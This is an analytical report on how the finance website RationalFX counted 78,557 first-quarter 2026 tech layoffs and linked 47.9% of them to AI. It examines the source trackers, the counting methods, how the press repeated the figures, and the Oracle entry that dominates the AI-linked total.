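# How RationalFX Attributed Tech Layoffs to AI in the First Quarter of 2026

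## What RationalFX published in April 2026

Technology companies have been laying off workers in large numbers since 2022, when the pandemic hiring boom ended. More recently, some have cited artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason. Several websites count these layoffs using news reports, company statements and official filings, and some also count how many are related to AI. In April 2026, RationalFX published one such count. It listed 78,557 tech layoffs worldwide since January and linked 37,638 of them (47.9%) to AI. Within days, technology sites were reporting that AI had caused almost half of the layoffs.

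A count of announcements cannot easily support such a strong claim. From here on, a layoff is "AI-linked" if a tally lists it as due to AI, whether or not AI caused it. The "AI share" is the number of AI-linked layoffs divided by all layoffs in the same tally. How well it reflects the jobs AI actually took depends on who labeled the layoffs and on what grounds.

### The publisher

Journalists who used RationalFX's figures have described the firm in different ways. LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) calls it a "foreign exchange comparison site". A Network World report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, calls it a "U.K.-based financial services company", and Dayanand (2026) calls it a "financial research platform" in *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026. Worst hit countries revealed*.

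The name RationalFX originally belonged to a firm that described itself in a company profile as a foreign exchange and international payments company, established in 2005 and based in London. City AM's *Funds not protected as Canary Wharf firm RationalFX goes under* identifies the founder as Rajesh Agrawal, a former deputy mayor of London. *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* (2023), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reports that the firm entered special administration on 29 November 2023 and that its directors had concluded it was insolvent. Special administration is an insolvency procedure for payment companies, in which administrators sort out which money belongs to customers. The company was still in special administration on 28 July 2025, the date of the High Court of Justice's *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re*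 (2025).

The layoff releases had begun by then. ITEdgeNews, a technology news site that covers Africa, ran one on 2 February 2025. So the RationalFX that counts layoffs is presumably not the payments firm in practice. It is unclear who operates under the name now, and "finance website" is about the most specific description one can safely give.

None of this makes the count wrong, since it draws on sources that others can check. ITEdgeNews (2026) printed the April release, including its closing invitation, "Feel free to use the data or graphics", on condition that the user credits RationalFX and links to the original. Links from news sites help a website rank higher in search results, and giving away statistics in return for them is a familiar kind of marketing. TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers, makes a very similar offer at the end of its own layoff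 release, printed in African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026). A publisher working this way gains more from a number that editors want to repeat than from footnotes, although the April release did contain some.

### The figures

RationalFX compiled the count from three websites (TrueUp, TechCrunch and the layoff tracker Layoffs.fyi) and from WARN notices, the advance warnings of mass layoffs that US law requires of larger employers. The ten largest entries in the ITEdgeNews text are these, with each company's share of the 78,557 added:

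| Company | Country | Layoffs | Share of all layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | United States | 25,254 | 32.1% |
| Amazon | United States | 16,000 | 20.4% |
| Block | United States | 4,000 | 5.1% |
| Meta | United States | 2,200 | 2.8% |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| ams OSRAM | Austria | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 1,900 | 2.4% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 1,700 | 2.2% |
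| Atlassian | Australia | 1,600 | 2.0% |
| CoverMyMeds | United States | 1,500 | 1.9% |

The ten make up 74% of the total, and Oracle and Amazon alone make up more than half. The count therefore reflects a few companies' decisions more than it reflects the industry as a whole. If RationalFX had the size or label of one large entry wrong, the AI share would be off by many percentage points.

In the release, RationalFX called Oracle's cuts "entirely AI-driven". It also attributed all 4,450 layoffs in Australia to AI, which were at WiseTech, Atlassian, the telecoms company Telstra (650) and Envato (200). It listed Block, the American payments company, among the firms that had explicitly presented their cuts as part of a move to AI-assisted work. If all 4,000 of Block's layoffs are counted as AI-linked, these companies account for 33,704 of the 37,638 AI-linked layoffs. The text of the release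 does not name the employers behind the remaining 3,934.

RationalFX's tally covers the first quarter of 2026, give or take a late entry around the start of April, though accounts of the period differ. RationalFX wrote that it had used announcements and reports "between January and March 2026". TweakTown and Index.vn (2026) both give the period as 1 January to 1 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026) has the count running "to April 2026", which could mean almost any date up to the article's publication. RationalFX's own projection is fairly strong evidence for a first-quarter count. The company forecast 318,592 layoffs for the whole of 2026 "if the current pace" held, which matches the tally of 78,557 divided by the 90 days from January to March and multiplied by 365.

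(The projection itself deserves little weight. It assumes, in effect, that another Oracle and another Amazon will come along every three months.)

### "Directly or indirectly"

The 47.9% figure is based on RationalFX's cautiously worded statement that 37,638 job reductions "have been attributed directly or indirectly to AI implementation and workflow automation". The statement does not specify whether the attribution was made by the employer, a reporter, or RationalFX's own staff when they filled in the spreadsheet. It also does not specify how indirect a connection can be and still count. The release states no rule for applying the AI label and refers readers to a full report for the "complete research methodology".

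RationalFX's remark about Oracle gives some idea of how broadly "indirectly" can be interpreted. RationalFX called the cuts entirely AI-driven, then immediately explained them as part of a shift towards "reallocating resources into automation and AI infrastructure". By that description, Oracle wanted the money for AI. RationalFX did not claim in the release that AI was doing the work of 25,254 people.

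RationalFX also qualified the figure. It called the AI total "heavily skewed by Oracle", which accounts for more than two thirds of it. It wrote that the way Block, Atlassian, WiseTech and Telstra had framed their cuts was "becoming harder to take entirely at face value". It added a prediction, credited only to "analysts", that many of the AI-attributed layoffs would end in quiet rehiring, often abroad and for lower pay.

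Alan Cohen, the RationalFX analyst whose comment closes the release, described the layoffs of 2026 as "several converging trends being reported under the same headline", among them the unwinding of pandemic hiring. Cohen pointed out that Oracle cut jobs after a 95% jump in net income and Amazon after record revenues of $716.9 billion, and that Meta was reducing staff while committing over $100 billion to AI infrastructure. Cohen did think there was a structural change, a reassessment of what human labour is worth beside automated systems, but said those systems are in many cases "still far from ready to replace it". Someone who read only the release, but read all of it, would not have concluded that AI had replaced 37,638 people.

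### From the release to the headlines

Most readers got the figures from news stories rather than the release. Nikkei Asia, the English-language arm of the Japanese business newspaper, built a story around the figures and an interview with Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant. Other sites then rewrote that story. It appears to have credited RationalFX, based on a summary on the news site Ben's Bites. It probably also kept the hedge, because Index.vn's retelling describes the roles as "linked directly or indirectly" to AI.

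On 8 April Tom's Hardware dropped the hedge, running an article by Jowi Morales under a headline that described almost half of the positions as "cut due to AI". The article credits the number to Nikkei and doesn't mention RationalFX. It also gives a cause that the release does not, attributing the 37,638 cuts to "the reduced need for human workers". Morales later mentions that Oracle had cut more than 10,000 positions, purportedly to pay for data centres, but doesn't note that Oracle accounts for most of the AI-linked total. That purported motive does not fit the article's explanation for the cuts.

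TweakTown named RationalFX but changed "directly or indirectly" to "directly linked". TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) omitted the source and suggested that the AI share might be too low because many companies cite only cost-cutting when they announce layoffs. That is a fair point and a reason to expect errors in both directions. TechRadar said the rise in layoffs probably resulted from AI replacing human roles or reducing the need for them, but then repeated Nikkei's suggestion that the cuts might be freeing up money for AI plans.

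Sites that worked directly from the release kept more of its cautions. The Standard CIO (2026), a Spanish-language publication, included the phrase "directa o indirectamente" ("directly or indirectly"), Oracle's two-thirds share and the warning about rehiring. The omissions occurred mainly in articles based on secondhand accounts.

RationalFX gave the American share of the layoffs as 76.7%, but 59,510 out of 78,557 is 75.8%. The Standard CIO, TweakTown and Index.vn all repeated 76.7%, and Tom's Hardware wrote "more than 76%", which shows how little the outlets checked the figures. Tech Jacks Solutions noted at the time that many outlets had reproduced the numbers, but that this was not independent verification because they all used the same source. The half a dozen articles that repeated the AI share therefore add no evidence for it beyond the original RationalFX report.

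The rewrites kept Hodjat's doubts, which partly made up for what they lost. Asked about the job cuts, Hodjat told Nikkei, "I don't know if they are directly related to actual productivity gains", and said that AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective", for instance when a company has hired too many people. Hodjat expected real productivity gains to take another six months to a year and the transition to be painful when they came. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both reported that Cognizant itself planned no staff cuts and expected to hire more junior workers.

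Later events cast doubt on that last assurance. At the end of April, Cognizant announced Project Leap, a programme combining more investment in AI with $200 million to $270 million in severance and other personnel costs. Business Today's *Cognizant to cut over 4,000 jobs as Project Leap shifts focus* (2026), citing a Mint report, put the cuts at over 4,000 jobs, though Cognizant gave no number. Hodjat may still have been right about the first quarter. The episode mostly shows that executives' statements about AI and jobs are weak evidence, even when they are sceptical.

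### What it means to link a layoff to AI

A tally like RationalFX's has to work largely from stated reasons, the explanations employers give in memos, filings or interviews. Most people who see the 47.9% want to know what would have happened to the same jobs without AI, which can be very different. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs and its chief executive attributes all the cuts to AI, but the company had overhired and would have cut 700 anyway. A tally based on stated reasons records 1,000 AI-linked layoffs, though only 300 of those jobs would have been kept without AI.

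Blaming AI for the other 700 is called AI washing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase at the India AI Impact Summit, in a remark that Tom's Hardware quoted beside the RationalFX figures. Altman said that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" and that there was also "some real displacement by AI", but that he did not know the percentages. The remark is very weak evidence about the size of the problem, because Altman sells the technology and gave no estimate. But it usefully defines AI washing as blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway, which an employer can do even if it is truthful about how much AI it uses.

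Even where AI did make the difference, it can have done so in more than one way. Four are worth keeping apart. (The sorting is not RationalFX's, and none of the press coverage uses it. It serves here to tell the company cases from one another.)

When a layoff is attributed to AI, most readers think of current replacement, where the employer cuts a job because AI already does its work. If Hodjat was right that real productivity gains were still months away, few of the first-quarter layoffs can be of this kind.

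In expected replacement, an employer cuts a job now because it expects AI to do the work later. If the employer is wrong, it will have to hire again. A researcher at TradingPlatforms, quoted by HR Dive (2026), saw the year's AI layoffs in general this way, calling them "pre-emptive cost cutting measures" by companies that mostly lacked systems able to replace a human worker completely.

In a spending shift, the employer cuts a job to free money for AI products or data centres, whether or not software could do the job. Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes*, quoted Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks US job cuts, on companies "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". The Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026), which used a nearly identical tally, explicitly placed Oracle's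 cuts in this category, describing them as "not the result of AI systems directly replacing workers at scale" but a way to fund infrastructure.

The last is the skills shift, where an employer cuts jobs to hire people with AI skills or enlarge an AI team. A company that dismisses 200 software testers and recruits 150 machine-learning engineers has made 200 layoffs because of AI, though its workforce has shrunk by only 50.

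One announcement can involve several of these at once, and employers seldom say in what proportion. If a company lays off workers to pay for data centres and would otherwise have kept them, the layoff passes the counterfactual test and is "due to AI". But the workers have not been "replaced by AI" if no machine does their work. The Tom's Hardware wording treats the two descriptions as the same.

The four also don't cover everything a tally might count. Roger Lee, who runs Layoffs.fyi, does publish a rule for his *AI Layoffs Tracker*, which counts any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether to fund AI investment, to replace humans, or to "respond to AI-driven market disruption". The third ground would include layoffs at a company that is shrinking because it lost customers to a rival's AI product, even if it has never used AI itself.

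## How the layoffs were counted

RationalFX merged four sets of layoff records kept by others rather than surveying employers. The sets have different rules about which layoffs to list, what number to enter and which date to use.

### WARN notices

The notices are named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, a 1988 US law. Under this law, a company that employs at least 100 people must announce a large layoff or the closure of a site 60 days ahead, according to Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026). A closure requires notice if at least 50 people at the site lose their jobs. If the site stays open, a layoff requires notice if it affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of the site's workforce. Some states, including California and New York, have stricter laws.

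WARN notices are better evidence than press estimates because employers supply the numbers, but many layoffs never produce a notice. LayoffTracker, a website that lists only WARN filings, notes in its methodology that small layoffs fall below the filing threshold, that some employers break the law by not filing, and that Arkansas, New Hampshire and Wyoming don't publish their notices. Other states publish only once a quarter, so data for the most recent weeks are always incomplete. This is a problem for RationalFX's tally, which came out within days of the end of the quarter it covered. WARN notices also don't cover workers laid off abroad.

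The notices also give little information about the reasons for layoffs. Some states release only the company's name, the number of workers and the date. New York's form includes a question about automation, but it covers only that state.

WARN notices also don't separate tech companies from other employers. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) includes December 2026 notices covering 2,346 workers at the ice cream maker Dreyer's and 875 at the telecoms company Comcast. Anyone who builds a tech tally from WARN data has to pick out the tech employers first.

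### TrueUp, TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi

TrueUp is a job search platform that also tracks layoffs. Its total includes people "either laid off or part of announced cuts", according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). In *Tech Layoffs 2026*, Gonzales (2026) warns readers not to treat the total as a count of completed layoffs, or of technical jobs only. The TrueUp figures that journalists quote are counts of layoff events and people, with no breakdown by reason.

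TechCrunch is a technology news site that publishes running lists of layoffs. PoweredByAI's *The running list* (2026) reproduces one from June 2026, which covers major tech layoffs where employers cited AI, so every entry has a stated reason. It leaves out smaller rounds, and presumably also those that only a reporter linked to AI. RationalFX must have used a different TechCrunch list, because the June one appeared after the tally, and RationalFX had been naming TechCrunch as a source since at least October 2025, when IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) covered an earlier edition of the tally.

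Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, began Layoffs.fyi in March 2020. Lee excludes rumours and lists a layoff only if the media reported it, the company announced it or someone otherwise verified it. Every entry links to its source. Layoffs.fyi describes its figures as "likely an undercount" because of this rule, and its *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* page asks readers to report anything missing.

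Layoffs.fyi has the clearest rule about AI of the four sources. But the table on Lee's AI page lists only the company, number of employees, percentage of staff, date and source, so a compiler who copied the AI label would not learn which of Lee's three grounds applied.

The three websites overlap a great deal. Lee relies partly on press reports, TechCrunch is part of the press, and TrueUp includes cuts that companies have only announced. A single memo from a chief executive can put the same number on all three, so their agreement shows little more than that they recorded the same announcement.

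### One layoff in four records

A hypothetical software company in San Francisco has 6,000 employees. On 10 February it announces it will cut "about 10%" of its staff, which a newspaper calculates to be 600 people. The company plans to lay off 180 people in San Francisco, close an office of 70 in Austin, cut 30 people from a larger office in Denver and make the other 320 cuts abroad. It files its WARN notices on 13 February, and the American layoffs take effect 60 days later, on 14 April.

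| Source | Likely entry | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | 600 | 10 February |
| TechCrunch | "about 10%", or 600 | 10 February |
| Layoffs.fyi | 600, with a link to the newspaper | 10 February |
| WARN notices | 180 in San Francisco, 70 in Austin | Notice on 13 February, layoffs on 14 April |

The 600 already includes the 250 people in the WARN notices, so the correct entry is 600. A compiler might miss the overlap, perhaps because the company filed under a subsidiary's name, and enter 850. If the company then amends the San Francisco notice from 180 to 200 and the state publishes the amendment as a new record, the total could reach 1,050. Amended notices are the most common reason for repeated filings, according to LayoffTracker, which merges them.

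Even the 600 is an estimate, because the company said "about 10%", and the real number might be 540 if some people move to other teams. All of the American employees are still on the payroll on 31 March, when a first-quarter tally closes. RationalFX nonetheless wrote in its release that 78,557 tech workers "have lost their jobs".

Dates can also lead to double counting across years. LayoffTracker's 2026 page includes ten Californian notices dated 28 October 2025 for layoffs on 26 January 2026. Those layoffs belong to 2025 if counted by announcement date and to 2026 if counted by layoff date. RationalFX used both announcements and WARN notices, so it could have counted the same round in its 2025 tally and again in its 2026 tally. The April release has no rule for preventing this.

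The largest entries show no obvious sign of double counting. The 4,000 layoffs listed for Block fit the company's planned reduction from roughly 10,000 employees to about 6,000, which TechNode Global (2026) reported from RationalFX's March edition. The 16,000 listed for Amazon is close to TrueUp's figure. RationalFX also offered its raw dataset for download, so readers could check it for duplicates.

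Estimates and layoffs counted before they happen are a bigger concern. Oracle's entry rose from 254 in the March edition to 25,254 in April, apparently because a round figure of 25,000 was added. TrueUp put the same layoffs at 30,000. PayPal announced in May that it would cut about 4,760 jobs over the next two to three years, according to *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS. (A lakh is 100,000.) By September, Layoffs.fyi's total for 2026 included cuts of about 4,000 or more at PayPal, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), though some of those employees may still be working there in 2028.

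### What counts as tech

RationalFX does not define "tech" in the release, and it seems to have accepted almost any company that a layoff tracker or technology reporter would cover. The ten largest entries include the semiconductor maker ams OSRAM, the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. Smaller entries include the electric scooter maker Ola Electric, the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, the Singapore-based home-design platform Livspace, and Telstra.

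Layoff counts normally define tech broadly. Layoffs.fyi's 2026 list also includes ASML and Ericsson, as well as the car maker Lucid Motors and the Indian food delivery company Zomato. A narrower definition would still leave some companies hard to classify, such as Amazon, which is both a retailer and a cloud provider. IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026) reported that in April TradingPlatforms, whose tally is nearly identical to RationalFX's, classified almost 19,000 layoffs as e-commerce. That number is hard to explain unless most of those layoffs were at Amazon.

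All these counts define tech workers by their employer, whatever their job. Uber's cuts in May fell on its People and Places division, which handles human resources, recruitment and offices, and IANS listed them among the month's tech layoffs. The car maker GM cut hundreds of IT jobs at around the same time, but a strict list of tech companies would leave those out. The "78,557 tech workers" are therefore people at companies that someone considered tech companies, including recruiters and office managers. The figure does not cover programmers in banks or hospitals.

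Counting the chip companies ams OSRAM and ASML as tech also affects the AI share. RationalFX wrote that Australia was the only country where it had tied every layoff to AI. Since ams OSRAM accounted for all of Austria's layoffs and ASML for all of the Netherlands', RationalFX can't have labelled either company's cuts as entirely AI-linked. If it labelled none of them as AI-linked, removing the two companies would cut the total to 74,857 and raise the AI share from "almost half" (47.9%) to "more than half" (50.3%).

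### Where the jobs were

RationalFX put the American share at 76.7%, but it should be 75.8%. The published figure would be right for a total of about 77,600, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The countries listed in the release add up to 76,687 layoffs, which leaves 1,870 in places it doesn't name. These slips are small compared with the problem of what "American" means here.

RationalFX appears to have assigned each layoff to the country where the company is headquartered. In TechNode Global's printing of the March edition, Seattle ranked first among cities, with 16,590 employees "affected worldwide", because Amazon is based there. The April release also counts all of Amazon's and Oracle's layoffs as American and all of ASML's as Dutch. The IEEE ComSoc article on the 2025 edition worded this more accurately, giving the share of cuts that "came from U.S.-based companies".

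Oracle dismissed thousands of people in March across the United States, India, Canada and Mexico, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). RationalFX's figure for India is only 1,620, spread over six companies, and the three it names are Flipkart, Ola Electric and the outsourcing firm HGS. RationalFX almost certainly counted Oracle's Indian employees in the American total.

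Correcting the 75.8% would require knowing where each company made its cuts. If 40% of Oracle's and Amazon's layoffs were outside the United States, the American share of the lost jobs would drop to about 55%, before adding the American jobs cut by foreign companies like Ericsson. The 40% is only an illustration, but the two companies are so large that any realistic figure would noticeably change the share.

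Companies based in the United States made about three-quarters of the cuts in the tally, but several outlets took the figure to show where the jobs were lost. TechRadar wrote that around three-quarters of the cuts had "occurred in the US alone". HR Dive, working from the TradingPlatforms version, compared the countries' layoffs with their populations, which only makes sense if people lost their jobs in the countries listed.

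### Other totals for the same quarter

*Tech Layoffs on Track to Hit 1M Since 2022* (Semjonova, 2026) cites a Layoffs.fyi count of 71,447 layoffs for the first quarter, as of early April. RationalFX's total is 10% higher, a small difference for these counts. TrueUp's first-quarter count was much higher, at roughly 101,000. That is its total for the year by mid-May, over 135,700 according to CFO Brew, minus about 18,600 layoffs in April and nearly 16,000 in May.

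In 2025 as a whole, by contrast, RationalFX counted 244,851 layoffs, as Slashdot reported. IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) puts TrueUp's count at 245,953. Layoffs.fyi counted about half as many. RationalFX probably took most of its total from TrueUp, since the two figures are so close.

RationalFX seems to have used a shorter list of layoffs than TrueUp in early 2026. TrueUp had already counted 59,121 people laid off in 171 events before Oracle's large March round, while RationalFX's count for the full quarter was 53,557 without the extra 25,000 for Oracle. The country figures in RationalFX's release imply at least 85 companies, close to the roughly 80 that Semjonova reported from Layoffs.fyi. One company can account for several events, but RationalFX probably missed or left out many small layoffs that TrueUp included. If employers in those small rounds cited AI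 less often than Oracle or Block did, leaving them out inflated the AI share.

None of the trackers' totals is final. *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023) reported on 3 January 2023 that Layoffs.fyi showed 153,160 layoffs for 2022. By April 2026, that total had risen 8% to 165,269. Totals can be expected to grow like this because some layoffs only come to light months later and readers keep sending in missing ones.

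Totals can also fall. On 6 August 2026, Layoffs.fyi listed 125,759 layoffs at 264 companies for the year so far, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026). On 2 September, Free Press Journal reported 123,305 at 289 companies. Lee had added a net 25 companies, but the total had fallen by 2,454, so he must have reduced or removed at least one existing entry. Neither article explains why, but the usual reasons would be that a company's own number replaced an estimate or that a duplicate was removed. The first-quarter figure also varied in early coverage. TechRadar gave 70,474, probably because its reporter checked the site on a different day.

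The 78,557 in the headlines is a snapshot, and news sites seldom go back to an old story when a tracker changes an entry. The newer tallies of this type don't always catch up either. TradingPlatforms still had Oracle at exactly 25,254 in August, although Oracle had reported in June that its workforce had fallen by 21,000 over twelve months. (A fall in headcount and a number of layoffs are different things, so the two figures can both be right.)

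### The projection for 2026

RationalFX's forecast of 318,592 layoffs for the year assumed that companies would keep up the first quarter's pace of about 873 a day. Such a forecast depends heavily on when it is made. In March, before the Oracle round, RationalFX had projected 264,730. In April, TradingPlatforms counted slightly more layoffs than RationalFX (80,117, according to the Oman Observer) but forecast fewer for the year, 306,193, presumably because it divided its count by a few more days.

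Layoffs this year have been below the pace needed to reach 318,592. TrueUp had counted 196,349 by 23 October, Gonzales reported, or about 663 a day. To reach 318,592 by the end of December, companies would have to announce about 122,000 more in 69 days, or over 1,700 a day. This comparison is generous to RationalFX, because TrueUp's first-quarter count was already much higher than RationalFX's.

The TradingPlatforms tally is a fairer test because it has the same figure for Oracle as RationalFX and almost the same total in April. IANS reported that it had reached 163,427 layoffs by 8 August. Starting from RationalFX's 78,557 at the end of March, that is about 653 layoffs a day, a quarter below the rate RationalFX had assumed. If that pace continued to the end of the year, the total would be around 258,000.

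Semjonova's less mechanical forecast did better. Applying RationalFX's method to Layoffs.fyi's first-quarter data would have given about 290,000 layoffs for 2026. Semjonova expected 120,000 to 155,000, noting that the year was tracking fairly close to 2024. By early September, with four months to go, the Layoffs.fyi total was just inside that range.

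## Oracle: 25,254 layoffs, all labelled AI

Oracle is an American company that sells database software, business applications and cloud computing. It accounts for 67% of the AI-linked layoffs in RationalFX's tally, so the accuracy of the AI share depends mostly on whether RationalFX counted and labelled Oracle's layoffs correctly.

In RationalFX's March edition, which ITEdgeNews (2026) also printed, Oracle ranked seventh among companies with AI-linked layoffs, with 254. RationalFX then linked about 20% of all tech layoffs to AI. By the April edition, the AI-linked total had grown by 28,400, and Oracle accounted for 25,000 of the increase.

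### Where the 25,000 came from

RationalFX gave no source for the extra 25,000 in its April release, which ITEdgeNews published as *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026). But the investment bank TD Cowen had estimated that Oracle might cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, and RationalFX probably added the midpoint of that range to the 254 layoffs it already had.

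This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the match could be a coincidence because 25,000 is a round number. That is less likely given that Skillsyncer, another site that counts layoffs, entered Oracle at 30,254, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026). That figure is the top of TD Cowen's range plus the same 254. Skillsyncer's total supposedly includes only layoffs "with reported headcount", but Oracle had not reported one.

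TD Cowen made its estimate about two months before the layoffs, in a research note on how Oracle could pay for its data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Oracle analyst warns of 30,000 layoffs, asset sale*, published at the start of February, dates the note to the previous week. According to Capacity's (2026) summary, Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion in capital spending, and layoffs might free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash. Oracle could also sell Cerner, its health technology business. India TV's *Oracle may lay off 30,000 employees as US banks pull back* (2026) adds that American banks had become reluctant to finance the data centres.

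TD Cowen's analysts started from a funding gap and looked at ways to close it. They could not have been counting people Oracle had dismissed, because the big round of layoffs had not happened yet. Their figures work out to savings of roughly $330,000 to $400,000 per job, which is high for one year's pay at a company with almost two-thirds of its staff outside the United States. The savings presumably cover more than a year, or more than wages.

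Later coverage made the estimate sound firmer. On the day of the layoffs, The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) presented TD Cowen's range as an estimate of how many people the cuts would affect. Canadian HR Reporter's *Oracle cuts up to 30,000 jobs worldwide* then cited The Next Web. RationalFX's tally gave the number as 25,254, which made it look exact.

### The layoffs of 31 March

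In early March, Bloomberg published the first detailed report of the plan. *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, 2026) described cuts across several divisions, intended to help Oracle manage its cash while it built AI data centres. Some would affect jobs that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. The cloud unit also had a hiring freeze. Executives neither confirmed nor denied the layoffs on the company's earnings call the following week, according to BenefitsPRO's *Oracle's potential mass layoff signals an AI trade-off* (2026).

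At about 6 a.m. on 31 March, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received emails from "Oracle Leadership". The Washington Times (2026) reported that neither their managers nor human resources had warned them. Their last working day was that same day, and they lost access to company systems almost immediately.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* quotes a copy of the email, reviewed by Business Insider, in which Oracle gave only vague reasons: its "current business needs" and "a broader organizational change". The quoted passage does not mention AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter, The Independent wrote that the phrase was widely taken to refer to the data centres. That may be a good guess, but Oracle did not tell its staff this.

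Most of what the press reported about the affected units came from employees. On Reddit and the professional forum Blind, they described cuts of at least 30% in teams at Revenue and Health Sciences and at SaaS and Virtual Operations Services. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent online.) LinkedIn posts pointed to Oracle Health, sales, cloud, customer success and the business-software division NetSuite, according to heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026). Such posts are decent evidence of where the layoffs fell but poor evidence of how many there were, since people in the worst-hit teams have the most reason to post.

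Oracle gave no worldwide total. *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending* (Pattanaik, 2026) cited two anonymous sources who had told CNBC that the layoffs numbered in the thousands. Indian news outlets reported 12,000 in India alone, which Oracle did not confirm. The firmest number from the day comes from a WARN notice Oracle filed for 491 employees in Washington state, about 2% of RationalFX's entry.

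### Gross cuts and net change

Oracle published better data in June, in its annual report for the fiscal year from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), Oracle reported about 141,000 full-time employees, down from about 162,000 the year before (Oracle, 2025). This was a drop of about 21,000, or 13%.

Some journalists took this as the number of layoffs. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) called it a "more concrete number" of people who had lost their jobs. But Oracle did not disclose how many employees the restructuring affected, as HRD's *Oracle's workforce down 21,000 amid AI-driven restructuring* notes.

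Gross cuts are all the jobs an employer eliminates. The net change in headcount also depends on how many people the employer hired and how many resigned, retired or left for other reasons. For Oracle's fiscal year, the relationship is:

layoffs = 21,000 + hires − other departures

The year also included layoffs before the period RationalFX covered. Eurofound, the EU agency that monitors large restructurings, recorded a plan from November 2025 to cut more than 3,000 jobs worldwide, including 404 in Romania. India TV put the late-2025 cuts at around 10,000. The table below combines each figure with two possible numbers for January to March 2026, RationalFX's 25,254 and the 10,000 at the low end of press reports. The last column assumes that 13,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, left for other reasons during the year. For simplicity, it ignores layoffs in other months.

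| Layoffs, January to March | Layoffs in late 2025 | Total layoffs | Hires minus other departures | Hires needed if 13,000 left for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,254 | 3,000 | 28,254 | +7,254 | 20,254 |
| 25,254 | 10,000 | 35,254 | +14,254 | 27,254 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 | −8,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | −1,000 | 12,000 |

Every row produces the same fall of 21,000, so the annual report can neither prove nor rule out 25,254 layoffs in one quarter. A smaller number is more plausible, though. For RationalFX's figure to be right, Oracle must have hired over 7,000 more people than left for other reasons, and perhaps twice that many, in a year when it was short of cash and had frozen hiring in its cloud unit.

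The fall in Oracle's headcount may understate its layoffs, which would favour RationalFX's figure. The Washington state layoffs took effect on 1 June, the day after Oracle counted its workforce. If Oracle still treated American employees on notice as staff, the 141,000 includes people it had already told to leave, perhaps several thousand.

The country figures are also inconclusive. Oracle's workforce fell by about 9,000 in the United States and 12,000 elsewhere. If Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India, as the Indian press reported, those layoffs alone would match the net fall outside the United States. Hiring abroad would then have had to offset all of Oracle's other foreign layoffs and departures.

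### The cost of severance

Oracle's restructuring costs are another way to check the number. Its annual report lists $1.84 billion in restructuring and other expenses, up from $374 million a year earlier. A Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026) described the full amount as severance and other exit costs, but $59 million was other operating expenses. Restructuring itself cost $1.78 billion.

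Oracle charged about $822 million to its 2026 restructuring plan in the three months that included the 31 March layoffs, almost as much as in the first half of its fiscal year. *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the charges had reached about $826 million by the end of the second quarter, in November. They had reached $982 million by the end of February, according to The Next Web, and $1,804 million by the end of May.

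If 25,000 people lost their jobs on 31 March, $822 million comes to about $33,000 each. Oracle may have recorded some of the cost before it sent the emails, because accounting rules can require a company to record severance once it is probable. But adding everything it charged from December to February raises the average only to $39,000. By comparison, if Oracle cut 10,000 jobs in late 2025, each cut cost about $83,000, and if it cut 3,000, each cost far more.

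At $83,000 per person, the charges from March to May would cover about 10,000 layoffs. This is weak evidence that RationalFX's entry is too high, because severance varies widely between countries, and a round with many employees in India would cost less per person than one concentrated in the United States or Europe. Oracle also expected up to $300 million of further costs under the plan.

### Oracle's stated reasons

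RationalFX called the cuts "entirely AI-driven", a claim Oracle has never made. In its 2025 annual report, Oracle warned investors that it periodically restructured its workforce because of changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions and "other internal and external considerations". It repeated the list in 2026 and added that adopting AI across its operations had led, and might continue to lead, to "reductions to our workforce".

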